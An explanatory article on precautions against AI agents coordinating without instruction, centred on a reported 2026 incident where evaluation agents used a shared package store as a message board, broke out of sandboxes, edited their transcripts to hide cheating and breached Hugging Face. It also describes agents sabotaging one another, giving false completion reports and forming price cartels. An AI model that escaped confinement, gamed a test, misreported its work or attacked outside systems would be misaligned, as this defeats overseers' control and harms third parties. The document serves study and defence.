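# Sandboxing, adversarial monitoring and scepticism toward agent self-reports as precautions against emergent AI coordination

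## What are the three precautions, and what should they prevent?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can run code, send requests and write files as well as answer questions. Companies now run many agents at once, often copies of one model, each with its own task. Such agents have sometimes begun to work together without being told to. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems.

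Security engineers and AI researchers commonly recommend three precautions. Sandboxing means running each agent in a restricted environment that limits which files, programs, credentials and networks it can reach. Adversarial monitoring means watching agents on the assumption that they may try to look harmless. Scepticism toward self-reports means giving little weight to what an agent says about its own actions, reasons, beliefs, abilities or intentions. Each precaution bears on a different claim about what an agent did, and evidence for one claim is easily mistaken for evidence for another.

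### An ordinary case

Suppose a software company leaves three coding agents running on its servers overnight. One repairs a fault in the login page, another replaces an outdated library, and the third writes tests for the billing code. All three are copies of the same model. A model by itself only produces text. It becomes an agent through its harness, the software that gives it instructions, tools and memory and carries out the actions it requests. If the model requests that a file be deleted, the harness either deletes the file or blocks the request. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, points out in *Demystifying evals for AI agents* that testing an agent means testing the model and the harness together. For safety purposes, the same model with broader permissions is a different agent.

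Each run leaves a transcript, a record, in order, of the agent's inputs, reasoning, actions and results. The reasoning is the chain of thought, the text a model writes before it acts or answers. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript from the outcome, which is the state of the world when the run ends. If a flight-booking agent says it has booked a flight, the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. Likewise, if the library agent says every test passes, the outcome is whether the tests pass when somebody else runs them.

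Now add a detail that is easy to overlook. Each agent has its own sandbox, but all three fetch software packages from one company store, a shared service that every sandbox can reach. The login agent cannot find a file it needs, so it leaves a note in the store requesting it. The billing agent comes across the note, uploads the file, and asks for something in return. Nobody provided the store for conversation, so the agents have made it into an unsanctioned channel. (The detail is not fanciful. OpenAI, in its technical report on the July incident, describes an agent leaving a note of just this sort during training in May 2026.)

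The two agents are now engaged in emergent coordination, which is joint behaviour by agents whom nobody instructed or equipped to act together, and in which each one's actions depend on the others'. If the company had given its agents a shared task board, their coordination would be designed rather than emergent. If all three had picked the same version of a library because they run on the same model, they would be acting alike but not coordinating, since each would have made the same choice without the other two. A note that nobody answers does not count as coordination either.

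### Why a group can matter when no member does

The concern is what a group of agents can do once it has a channel like this file, although none of these three agents is dangerous and the file may be harmless.

Anthropic measured some of this with agents that it did equip to cooperate. In *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), it gave 45 agents a virtual machine each, a shared forum and the same prompt to find vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects. The agents built their own tools and came to specialise in particular kinds of flaw. Running on Claude Mythos Preview, the group found 266 vulnerabilities, while independent agents each assigned a fixed location found 21. However, the group used about four times as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes) and could search anywhere. Within the code assigned to the independent agents, the two methods were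 about equally efficient per vulnerability. Only 12 findings overlapped, so the group found vulnerabilities that the independent agents, working as assigned, did not.

A group of agents can also continue its work after individual members stop. If the login agent's run ends at two in the morning, its notes stay in the store, and an agent that starts at three can begin from them. Limiting how long each agent may work therefore doesn't limit how long the group's work continues. OpenAI's lessons from July include that agents can "persist across tasks, share discoveries, build on one another's progress". METR found that agents in that incident divided labour and handed work to a designated successor. It judged that they reached milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone, but added that the difficulty of those milestones is hard to gauge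 without further experiments.

A developer who tests agents one at a time and finds that none can do some harmful thing therefore still doesn't know whether several could do it together. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* treats this as the main lesson of July for anyone buying such systems, and recommends testing agents as a team.

Some behaviour appears only when there is more than one agent, so tests of a single agent cannot reveal it. In another experiment that Anthropic describes, three copies of one model were each told to rewrite the same program in a different language, with no indication at first that the others existed. They soon mistook one another for saboteurs. They disabled each other's accounts, killed each other's processes and disguised their own code as a rival's.

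Many of those runs then ended in a truce, including 98 per cent of the runs with the model Mythos 5. In many of these, the agents apologised, removed their malicious code and asked for a human to step in. Nobody had told them to negotiate, so this was also emergent coordination, and it was mostly welcome. But in several Mythos 5 runs, the agents settled the dispute by holding a performance contest among the languages, and the losers then dropped the tasks their users had given them. That decision belonged to the users, so an operator would want to know about coordination even when it is friendly.

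### "It could not", "it did not", "it did not mean to"

In the morning the company finds changes in its billing records that nobody ordered, and it suspects the library agent. One might defend the agent in three ways.

A sandbox supports the claim that an agent could not have taken a particular action. Because this claim is about the environment, it holds whatever the agent was trying to do, and it covers runs that nobody watched. But it depends on the unstated condition that the barrier has no gaps, including gaps that its builders don't know about and that a more capable agent might find. In July, the agents got out through previously unknown flaws in the package store itself.

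Monitoring supports the claim that an agent did not do something. For example, a person or another model reads the transcript of a run and finds no change to the billing records. This finding applies only to that run, and it depends on a complete record and an attentive reader. An agent that wants to look harmless is working against that reader, and a monitor that catches careless agents may still miss careful ones. The monitoring therefore has to be adversarial, meaning that its designers test it against agents that try to evade it.

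Scepticism toward an agent's account of its own intentions is needed only when the other two precautions have failed. Suppose an agent was able to reach and change real records, and it now says it took them for a test copy. The right repair depends on whether that is true. If the agent made a mistake, clearer labels may be enough. If it changed the records because doing so helped it finish its task, it will probably find another route next time, even with clearer labels. The log of its actions may look the same in both cases, and the explanation comes from the model under suspicion. Unlike sandboxes and monitors, scepticism toward self-reports doesn't produce evidence; it is a rule against relying on evidence that is too weak for the purpose.

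Using the word "mean" doesn't require a view about machine minds. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) uses words such as "believed" only as shorthand for what an agent observably did and said. Here the question can be treated as one of prediction, by asking which goal best explains the action and what an agent with that goal would do next.

Agents also offer self-reports in support of the other two claims ("I had no access to billing", "I changed nothing"). These are easier to deal with because someone can check them against the sandbox's settings or the state of the files. Checking is worthwhile even when nobody suspects deceit. Shapira and colleagues had twenty researchers spend two weeks testing agents that had email, file storage and the ability to run commands. In several cases, an agent reported that a task was complete when the state of the system showed otherwise.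 One agent was pressed to delete an email containing a secret but had no tool for deleting emails. It reset its own email setup instead, announced that the reset was complete, and lost access to its mail, without a reliable check that the secret was gone. The researchers aimed to show that such failures happen, not to measure how often, but the case shows that an agent can make a false report while trying to be obliging.

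Chain of thought is hard to place in these categories. Monitors read it as evidence of what the agent was doing because it is part of the transcript. But it is also the model's own description of what it was doing, so it partly shares the weakness of a self-report.

The three claims differ in strength. If the agent could not reach the billing records, then it did not change them, and there is no need to ask about its motive. The weaker claims do not establish the stronger ones. A clean transcript does not show that the sandbox would have held if the agent had tested it, and billing records changed with an innocent motive are just as wrong.

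All three precautions are less reliable with groups of agents. Sandboxing each agent may justify the claim that it could not reach the internet without justifying the claim that the agents could not reach each other, which depends on everything the sandboxes share. Someone who reads transcripts one at a time may find each one harmless and miss harm that comes from the actions in combination. An agent that did one small part of a joint task can report that part honestly without knowing what the whole task was for.

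### Where the ideas come from

All three precautions are older than AI agents. Sandboxing descends from a problem that the computer scientist Butler Lampson set out in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973). A customer wants to run someone else's program on private data and be sure that it cannot pass the data to the program's owner. Lampson pointed out that a leak is worse than bad work because bad work shows up in wrong results, whereas a leak generally leaves no sign.

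Lampson then listed ways data might get out. Some are obvious, such as a file that the owner collects later, or a direct message. Others use things that nobody built to carry information, such as the amount on the bill for the service, whether a file is locked at a given moment, or how heavily the program loads the machine. Lampson called the last of these a covert channel. His simplest rule, total isolation, forbids a confined program to call any other program, and he dismissed it as impractical. His workable rule is that any program a confined program calls must be trusted or confined. Under that rule, the company's package store must be trusted or confined, and it is neither if agents can leave notes in it. Lampson thought a trustworthy system was possible in principle, by finding and blocking every channel, but he doubted that there was "any rigorous way of identifying every channel"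 in a moderately complex system. Where blocking a channel is too burdensome, he suggested limiting how much it can carry.

Lampson's leaking program had an owner outside who knew where to look. In the modern case, the agents in the package store were each confined and found each other without any such arrangement.

Monitoring descends from intrusion detection, which searches a computer's activity records for signs of misuse. In a 1980 report on computer security monitoring, James Anderson warned of a "clandestine" user who could work beneath the level at which the machine kept records. Dorothy Denning's *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987) was based on the premise that misuse shows up as a departure from normal patterns of use. This premise suits agents less well than it suited office workers, because it is harder to know what is normal for an agent.

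Psychologists have long doubted self-reports. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers choosing among four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but when asked for their reasons, none mentioned its position. They gave plausible reasons in good faith but did not identify the cause. This shows that a sincere explanation can be wrong, though whether language models resemble people in this respect is an empirical question.

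### Two ways to be wrong

The precautions should guard against harm from coordination that nobody wanted. To do that, the people running them must avoid two errors of judgement.

One mistake is to miss real coordination. This can happen even when an organization already has the evidence. OpenAI reports that its responders traced odd traffic to an improvised message board in late June 2026, but that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response were unaware of the board and its significance. It can also happen because there are no messages to find. Anthropic ran a pricing game among agents that each sought their own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. With every direct channel removed, they still matched one another's prices to the penny through a public list, which Anthropic counts as collusion. Matching prices is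 weaker evidence than an agreement, since sellers with identical costs may match prices through ordinary competition. But it shows that a search for messages can find nothing while agents continue to respond to each other.

The opposite error is to see coordination where there is none. When Anthropic started a swarm of agents on one game-building project at the same moment, 18 of 30 gave a branch of the code the same name. Anthropic's explanation is that copies of one model tend to make the same choice in similar circumstances. People can also fake the appearance of coordination. Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, drew headlines in early 2026 for posts that seemed to show machine consciousness emerging. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) recounts how Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that several of the most widely shared screenshots either traced back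 to human marketing accounts or showed posts that had never existed on the platform.

Loose language makes both errors easier. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, complain that researchers usually call a system emergent on informal grounds, so nobody can compare or properly dispute such claims.

A watcher who labels behaviour as coordination more readily will miss fewer cases but raise more false alarms. Mistaking coincidence for communication, or the reverse, also leads to the wrong fix. Closing the package store to notes would not have prevented the 18 identical branch names, because those agents had passed no notes to each other. Giving every agent a different model would make such coincidences rarer, but agents with access to the notes in the store could still read them.

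## What happened in the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident?

OpenAI and METR published separate accounts of the incident on 26 August 2026. OpenAI's account covers April to the end of July, and in it OpenAI tries to explain why its agents behaved as they did. METR's account covers mostly 7 to 13 July and is based on the agents' messages and transcripts. METR's investigators were two of its staff members, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims. But OpenAI drew in part on their findings, so agreement between the two accounts isn't always independent confirmation.

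The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability with 898 tasks. Each task gives an agent a program and a specific flaw in it. The agent must use the flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, which proves that it got in. OpenAI switched off some of its usual safeguards for the test to measure the models' full capabilities. The sandboxes had no direct connection to the internet. OpenAI hosted a copy of Artifactory, a package store made by JFrog, on its research network, and all the agents installed software from it.

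METR estimates that about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. OpenAI had trained the internal model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents.

### The first message board

The incident began in training on 8 May, when an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet from documents on the internet. Its sandbox blocked access to them, so the task was impossible as set. The agent tried to get out through the package store, failed, and accidentally left a file there. Four days later, an agent that lacked a protein database file left the first note. By 13 May, other agents were finding such notes and adding their own. They could do this without breaking anything because OpenAI had given them all the same login for the store, which let them write to it.

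By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in the store to reach the internet, partly by using information from the board. Around the same time, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the board and noticed cases of forbidden internet access. OpenAI does not mention any action that followed.

On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights over the store through a different flaw. The next day, a security tool flagged unusual scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym agents that were using the store to post messages to each other and to reach other systems, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.

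The responders deserve some allowance. ExploitGym agents are supposed to hack things, so signs of hacking during a run must have looked less alarming than they would have elsewhere. But the responders had also found the message board, which nothing in the test called for.

The run continued for another week, until the volume of agent activity knocked out the store late on 4 July. On 5 July, responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, rebuilt it, removed the shared login from new runs and blocked the routes they knew about. OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July.

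The leaders of the response still didn't know about the board, so OpenAI repaired the store as one would after an ordinary break-in. Such a repair closes the hole but doesn't change agents that have learned to look for one another, and OpenAI says the internal model had been in training while the first board and its internet access were available. The company concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Axios made the same point in its headline, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

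### The second board and the attack

OpenAI then launched tens of thousands of agents, some with budgets that let them run for days. Agents reached a public website shortly after midnight UTC on 8 July, about three hours after the earliest runs in METR's records began. By late afternoon, some agents were exchanging messages through the rebuilt store.

At about 23:00 an agent that would call itself PHASEONE10841 posted the first message on what became the main board. Its task was one of the impossible ones. The flaw it had to use could not reveal the flag, because the program discarded the flaw's output. After hours of testing what it could write to the store, the agent asked the others for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July the board's roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. They were still a small minority of the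 agents OpenAI had launched.

Within hours, the agents on the board had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, so they could produce the right one for any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check their transcripts and reject a flag obtained by the wrong route. They spent days trying to disguise how they had obtained the flags, and some altered parts of their own transcripts to do so. METR's understanding is that OpenAI ran no such check, and that the agents could have scored perfectly just by submitting their flags.

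The agents turned to Hugging Face for clues about the scorer. On 10 July, an agent found working credentials that Hugging Face users had left publicly exposed, and posted them to the board. Early on 11 July, the same agent found a flaw that made a Hugging Face server disclose internal files. Hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join in. That afternoon, another agent got Hugging Face's servers to run its commands, and in under 13 hours the agents went from running code on a single machine to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers. According to OpenAI, they ran code on 41 production servers in all and downloaded four private code repositories. They also took credentials for Hugging Face's internal network and messaging system.

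Besides the total of about 700 attackers, METR reports that over 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack's main period quickly joined the attack, though some may have done so only briefly. METR counted only agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, so the figure shows how readily agents already using the board switched to attacking a real company. It can't be applied to the tens of thousands of agents that never used the board.

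At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped running at the same moment. All eleven agents that METR's analysis had identified as the attack's main coordinators were gone by then or soon after. METR doesn't know why, but suspects that an outside process killed them. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. Nobody knows how far the group would have got if its coordinators had kept running.

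### Detection and shutdown

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had broken into its systems. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected.

The alert that exposed the truth came on 19 July, 54 days after the first internal sighting of the board. It concerned agents' attacks on OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company says these attacks played no part in the Hugging Face breach. The agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the tool that was monitoring the network. In a separate run that day, agents powered by a different internal model found key material that earlier agents had left in the store and used it to regain administrator access, without needing to communicate with them.

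Responders began stopping ExploitGym runs the same day. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stashed with an outside service. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials after the break-in to its systems, and that its investigation had turned up OpenAI's package store. OpenAI publicly disclosed the incident on 21 July.

OpenAI reported by 23 July that it had stopped all work involving the internal model's family, but it did not halt all training and use of the model itself until 25 July. It then discovered one more saved version still running, which it shut down on 29 July. OpenAI has since redesigned its isolation, and it says its current monitoring would have paged staff more than a day before the breach. Axios reports that in late August Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company and other states asked it to preserve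 documents.

### Why the agents did it

Both accounts start with the impossible tasks. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22 per cent) had never been solved by any model in OpenAI's internal testing, yet these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board. On these figures, an unsolved task was nearly fifty times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

A task that has never been solved may still be solvable. METR cites an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs cannot be broken through the intended flaw, which doesn't quite fit the number of tasks never solved. Either models reached some of their correct answers by another route, or the estimate is too high.

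An agent that can solve its task submits an answer and stops, but one that can't has time left and a reason to look around, perhaps for another version of the software or a published solution. That search leads it to the package store, where it finds other agents in the same position. The agents that met on the board were therefore the ones with the strongest reason to cheat.

The agents' persistence gave them time to do this. OpenAI had allowed some agents far more reasoning than its products do, and it found that agents allowed more reasoning were more likely to end up on the board. Hard tasks also take longer, so these figures alone don't show how much of the effect came from persistence and how much from difficulty.

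The third cause is training, which makes it less clear that the coordination was "emergent". OpenAI trains its most capable models to share work through an official collaboration tool. It reviewed old training records and found that, in rare cases, agents had improvised their own channels when the tool was switched off, and that training had reinforced this. During one run that fed into the internal model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly flat, but the rate of more serious kinds, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply. Agents also probed their surroundings more. In one exercise, an agent that had to rebuild a hidden program found a way to copy the original, and training rewarded it for the result.

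OpenAI believes that the improvised collaboration grew out of practice with the official tool. That is plausible, but the company reports no experiment in which it trained a comparable model without the tool. If OpenAI is right, training had made these agents inclined to work together, and they did so in July without being told to.

### How the group worked

Ten hours after the board began, a new agent with the same task and a much larger remaining budget introduced itself to PHASEONE10841. The older agent handed over its notes, and the new agent became the board's main organiser, sending out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. METR picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had at some point received work that traced back to the new agent.

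The agents also made rules, using words such as HOLD and VETO to stop one another from interfering with shared resources. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, 19 of them published keys so that others could verify their messages. The rules often failed. For example, one agent announced a risky plan, waited about 40 seconds for objections, and went ahead when none arrived.

Some of the group's research required an agent to risk its own task. For example, an agent might try to crash its own target program to see whether a modified copy would replace it. If the experiment failed, the agent had almost no chance of completing its task. The chief organiser appointed recruiters, who looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to volunteer. One agent promised to take part, tried to put it off for two hours, and was pressed by another, which argued that the results would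 help hundreds. It wrote in its reasoning, "Rational expected aggregate: sacrifice". METR could not confirm that it followed through. Another agent, which had invented a different kind of risky experiment, called off its attempt minutes before submitting because it judged the danger to its score too great.

METR sees such cases as showing a general inclination to help "peers", and it did not notice agents using others' work while contributing nothing. However, by METR's count, among 100 agents that joined the attack in the busiest hour, 97 showed interest in learning about the scorer and 89 in finding solutions or records of earlier attempts. Only 21 mentioned helping others, and 25 were acting on an assignment or a division of labour. The categories overlap, and METR did not check the classifications in detail. Most agents, then, thought they had something to gain for their own task. The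 volunteers, and the agents that built tools for tasks other than their own, are better evidence that agents took on one another's goals.

The two accounts differ on what the agents wanted from Hugging Face. OpenAI describes them as looking for solutions online. METR found that about 60 per cent of those 100 agents mainly wanted information about the scorer and about 30 per cent mainly wanted solutions or other agents' records, though it adds that the two motives are often hard to tell apart. This matters for prevention because hiding the answers better would not have removed the main motive METR found.

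### Refusals, and silence

Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One justified continuing by writing, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

METR found one agent that refused outright because it judged that another agent's uploads to Hugging Face were malicious and that it should stay away. A second agent held back from restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines because of the "huge ethical risks" (METR's paraphrase), but it kept using stolen credentials.

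In one case, an agent discovered that it could send email from a hijacked account and proposed to the board that it write to the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. Another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering, meaning the manipulation of people to get into a system, and the first agent complied. Both were working from a sandbox that agents had broken into, so they applied their scruples selectively. Still, the exchange shows that agents could use messages to restrain their peers as well as recruit them.

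No agent reported its concerns to a human. METR searched all its transcripts and found only three to six cases in which an agent considered doing so. One reasoned that reporting exposed credentials wasn't its task. Another noted that there was no user to notify. Some reported their concerns to the message board instead.

### A freak event or a warning?

OpenAI calls the incident "an outlier scenario involving a rare and unexpected confluence of events", by which it means the combination of impossible tasks, long persistence and messages that drew agents away from their goals. Some of its evidence supports this. The main model was a research prototype, and the agents ran without the instructions and safeguards used in OpenAI's products. In a test built afterwards, adding the software and instructions that OpenAI uses for ChatGPT could reduce the tendency to break into infrastructure during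 ExploitGym more than a hundredfold.

Cotra, writing in a personal capacity, called the incident a major warning shot and perhaps the last clear one. She judged it to be more than halfway from the cheating that researchers knew of six months earlier to a full AI takeover, which she imagines starting with agents that gain control of an AI company from within. She expects that within about six months, agents will probably be able to set up a hidden, lasting operation inside such a company. OpenAI also used the words "warning shot" when it released its report, but it described a set of faults that it can fix, whereas Cotra sees a trend in what agents are willing and able to do.

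OpenAI's account is weakest where it uses the word "rare". The three factors it cites were not independent, since impossible tasks kept persistent agents searching and the search led them to the messages. The factors had also come together before July, which was unusual for its scale. Agents built one board in May and another within three days of the store's rebuilding. OpenAI researchers told METR that the models had tended to set up several kinds of improvised boards since at least May. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta both disclosed, in the weeks after the attack, that their own models had hacked real systems during testing.

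Cotra's "more than halfway" is harder to assess because nobody has a scale for measuring it. The agents were trying to get a passing score, and METR found only rare and weak signs that they tried to hide from people. Cheating on a test and seeking lasting control of a company may take many of the same skills, but the July records show agents trying to do only the first. Cotra grants that these agents were not trying very hard to be stealthy. She worries that they easily could have been, but we can't tell from the records whether that is true.

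### What the investigators could not examine

OpenAI set the dates for METR's investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. The investigation did not cover the message boards in training since May or the attack on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. It also did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, or how well OpenAI's safeguards and response had worked. METR saw only one transcript from before the store was rebuilt on 6 July.

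The terms are open to criticism, much of it based on what METR itself disclosed. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. It limited the investigators to thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, while their private version had over a hundred. They could not run the internal model themselves. METR took no fee but accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. It also admits it knew the report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected "judgment calls" in drafting and editing. It stands by its conclusions and says that, apart from the removals noted in the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to them.

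The investigation's findings depended on how much access OpenAI gave. The original plan was for two days on OpenAI's premises. By the end of a second visit, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI later estimated to hold roughly 30 per cent of the activity related to the attack. They discovered that agents had successfully altered some of the records only on a third visit, when they had about 1,300 transcripts covering a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board. If OpenAI had kept to the original plan, the published account would have lacked that finding. OpenAI's account is still the only source for the events of May and June and for the explanation of how training produced the behaviour.

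## How can coordination be told from agents merely behaving alike?

The messages that the July agents left on a board show directly that they were in contact. The evidence is usually less direct. If two AI agents set prices for rival online shops, and one morning both raise the price of the same kettle to £32, there are at least four possible explanations.

Two agents may both charge £32 because they run on the same model, have similar instructions and read the same notice from a wholesaler, even if neither knows that the other exists. One agent may instead have followed the other's public price, which is tacit adaptation. The two may also have exchanged messages. Or a person may have told both agents what to charge, in which case the coordination is real but the agents are only carrying it out.

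Researchers who study cartels already distinguish explicit from tacit collusion. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes explicit collusion as taking place through meetings or messages, and tacit collusion as firms watching and matching one another's moves. It cites a simulation by Calvano and colleagues in which simple learning programs in a pricing game learned to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating.

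Only tacit adaptation and communication can be emergent coordination, because only they make the agents' actions depend on each other without anybody arranging it. Agents that behave alike because of a common cause can still do a lot of damage without conspiring. Anthropic asked agents to manage job queues for a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, they swamped it with automated requests, up to 30 a second. One run produced 2.4 million job requests, of which the system accepted 117.

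### A test for dependence

Let X be what one agent does, Y what the other does, and Z everything that both of them received, such as the model, the instructions and the wholesaler's notice. The question is whether X still helps to predict Y once Z is known. Information theory has a quantity for this, called conditional mutual information:

I(X;Y|Z) = Σ p(x,y,z) · log₂ [ p(x,y|z) / ( p(x|z) · p(y|z) ) ]

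The fraction compares how often two actions occur together, given the same inputs, with how often they would occur together if the agents chose independently. If these frequencies are always equal, every logarithm is zero, and so the total is zero. A total above zero means something connects the agents beyond the inputs in Z. The total is measured in bits, where one bit is the information needed to settle a fifty-fifty question.

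Over 200 mornings, the wholesaler's notice reports rising costs on 100 and falling costs on the other 100. Each morning, agents A and B each charge either a high price or a low one. The table gives invented results for two pairs of agents, a separate pair that have no contact and a linked pair that respond to each other.

| | Both high | Only A high | Only B high | Both low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
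| Separate pair, costs rising | 81 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| Separate pair, costs falling | 1 | 9 | 9 | 81 |
| Separate pair, all mornings | 82 | 18 | 18 | 82 |
| Linked pair, costs rising | 41 | 9 | 9 | 41 |
| Linked pair, costs falling | 41 | 9 | 9 | 41 |
| Linked pair, all mornings | 82 | 18 | 18 | 82 |

In both pairs, the two prices match on 164 of 200 mornings, and A's price carries about 0.32 bits of information about B's if we ignore the notice.

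On mornings with rising costs, B in the separate pair charges the high price 90 per cent of the time, whether A charges the high price (81 mornings out of 90) or the low one (9 out of 10). A's price therefore adds no information about B's beyond what the notice already gives, and the conditional mutual information is zero. In the linked pair, B charges the high price 82 per cent of the time when A does and 18 per cent when A doesn't. Taking the notice into account doesn't change these figures, so the conditional mutual information is still 0.32 bits.

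The test is only as reliable as the list of inputs in Z. An investigator who didn't know about the notice would find 0.32 bits in the separate pair too and wrongly call them linked. Unrecorded instructions from one person to both agents would cause the same error, because they are a shared input missing from Z.

A result of zero can also mislead. If two agents agree to charge £32 every day, their prices never vary, so neither price helps to predict the other. Testing agents two at a time can miss a pattern among three. If A and B each choose a high or low price by tossing a coin, and C charges the high price exactly when A and B differ, every pair looks independent even though A's and B's choices together determine C's.

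One agent's behaviour can depend on another's without the two cooperating. A shop that always undercuts its rival by a penny bases its price on the rival's just as closely as a shop that always matches it.

### Three practical controls

Nobody can list everything in Z for a language model, because Z includes whatever habits the model picked up in training. Experimenters can change the set-up instead.

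One control is to cut a channel between the agents. If they then stop behaving alike, the channel probably mattered. In Anthropic's pricing game, the agents' prices still matched after they lost their private channel, but they could still see the public price list. Hiding the list as well would show whether they were following one another or would have settled on those prices anyway. If the agents also need the channel for their work, as they would a package store, their behaviour may change for that reason alone.

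Another control is to shuffle the partners. The investigator compares agent A's record from one run with agent B's record from a different run with the same set-up. These agents never interacted, so any match between them must come from what the runs have in common. If real partners match no more often than shuffled ones, the match is no evidence of coordination. When Anthropic asked agents to write short fiction and critique each other's work, agents in several separate runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission", though nobody had suggested a subject. Agents within one run might have copied the title from each other, but its recurrence across runs points to the model as the source.

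The shuffle has to mix only runs that took place under the same conditions. In the kettle example, shuffling the separate pair across all 200 mornings would cut their matches from 82 per cent to about 50, so they would look linked. Shuffling only among mornings with the same notice would leave the figure at 82 per cent.

The experimenter can also replace one agent with a recording of its behaviour in an earlier run. The recording can't respond to the live agent, so if the two produce the same joint result as before, that result didn't need both agents to react to each other. This control most directly tests whether each agent's behaviour depends on the other's, but it only works if the experimenter can rerun the set-up. After a real incident, investigators mostly have logs, and shuffling the records may be the only one of these controls they can still use.

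### Ten agents and a hidden number

Riedl's *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) used shuffles of this kind on 600 groups of ten agents, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Each agent picked a number from 0 to 50, and the ten numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents couldn't see one another's guesses and didn't know how many others there were. After each round they learned only whether the group's total was too high or too low. If all ten react to this feedback in the same way, the total swings back and forth past the target, so a group does better when its members react differently.

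A third of the groups got only the rules. Another third also got a persona for each agent, such as an engineer with a taste for classical music. The rest got personas and were told to think about what the other agents might guess and to complement them.

Riedl measured how well the agents' current guesses predict what the group does next, rather than calculating I(X;Y|Z) itself. He looked for synergy, meaning information that agents carry together but not individually, and compared the results with data shuffled in two ways. One shuffle swapped guesses between agents within a round, which removes the link between each guess and the agent that made it. The other shifted the guesses in time, which keeps each agent's habits but breaks the alignment between agents.

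He found signs of synergy under all three sets of instructions. His strictest comparison was with simulated agents that each narrow the range by halving it and ignore the others. Only the groups told to think about others beat that baseline (p = 0.025, so chance alone would produce a result that strong about one time in forty).

The finding is more fragile than the abstract suggests. When Riedl used a simpler correction for trends over time in the same analysis, the result for those groups was no longer significant (p = 0.991), which he attributes to sparse data. His measures also rank the conditions differently. On a measure that compares agents in pairs, 37 per cent of the groups with plain instructions showed significant synergy, but only 18 per cent of those told to think about others did. On a measure of the whole group, about 3.5 per cent of groups passed a threshold that 5 per cent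 should pass by chance, though his pooled test across all the groups was strongly positive. An operator could not use a tool like this to determine whether a single suspicious group of agents was coordinating.

These agents could not send messages, so any coordination among them was tacit adaptation through the shared feedback. The clearest case came from agents whose prompt asked them to complement the group, which means it doesn't show agents coordinating without being asked to. The coordination also didn't help much with the game, since success rates did not differ significantly between the three conditions.

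### A price cartel among vending machines

Andon Labs, a company that tests how AI models run businesses, gives a model a simulated vending machine and $500, and tells it to make as much money as it can. In the single-player version, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged just over $8,000 across five runs, according to Futurism, and Gemini 3 Pro just under $5,500. In the Arena version, several models each run a machine at the same location, which tends to start price wars.

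In February 2026, Opus 4.6 responded to that competition by organising a cartel. The website Claude World reports that Opus 4.6 recruited all three of its rivals, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* mentions only one rival and only the price of water. After reaching an agreement, Opus 4.6 wrote, "My pricing coordination worked!"

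Communication fits best of the four explanations, because one agent made a proposal and at least one other accepted it. If Claude World is right about who joined, the cartel included models from three companies, which makes a shared model an unlikely explanation. No account of the episode mentions a person who suggested the cartel.

But "worked" is the model's own verdict, and agents can agree in words without acting together. In a July 2026 round reported by TechCrunch and quoted in Reece (2026), three models were all buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. The others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14. Someone who read only the messages and not the prices would have wrongly reported a cartel. Sol's price cut did depend on the promise it had extracted, so the agents' actions were connected through communication, but the agents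 were not cooperating.

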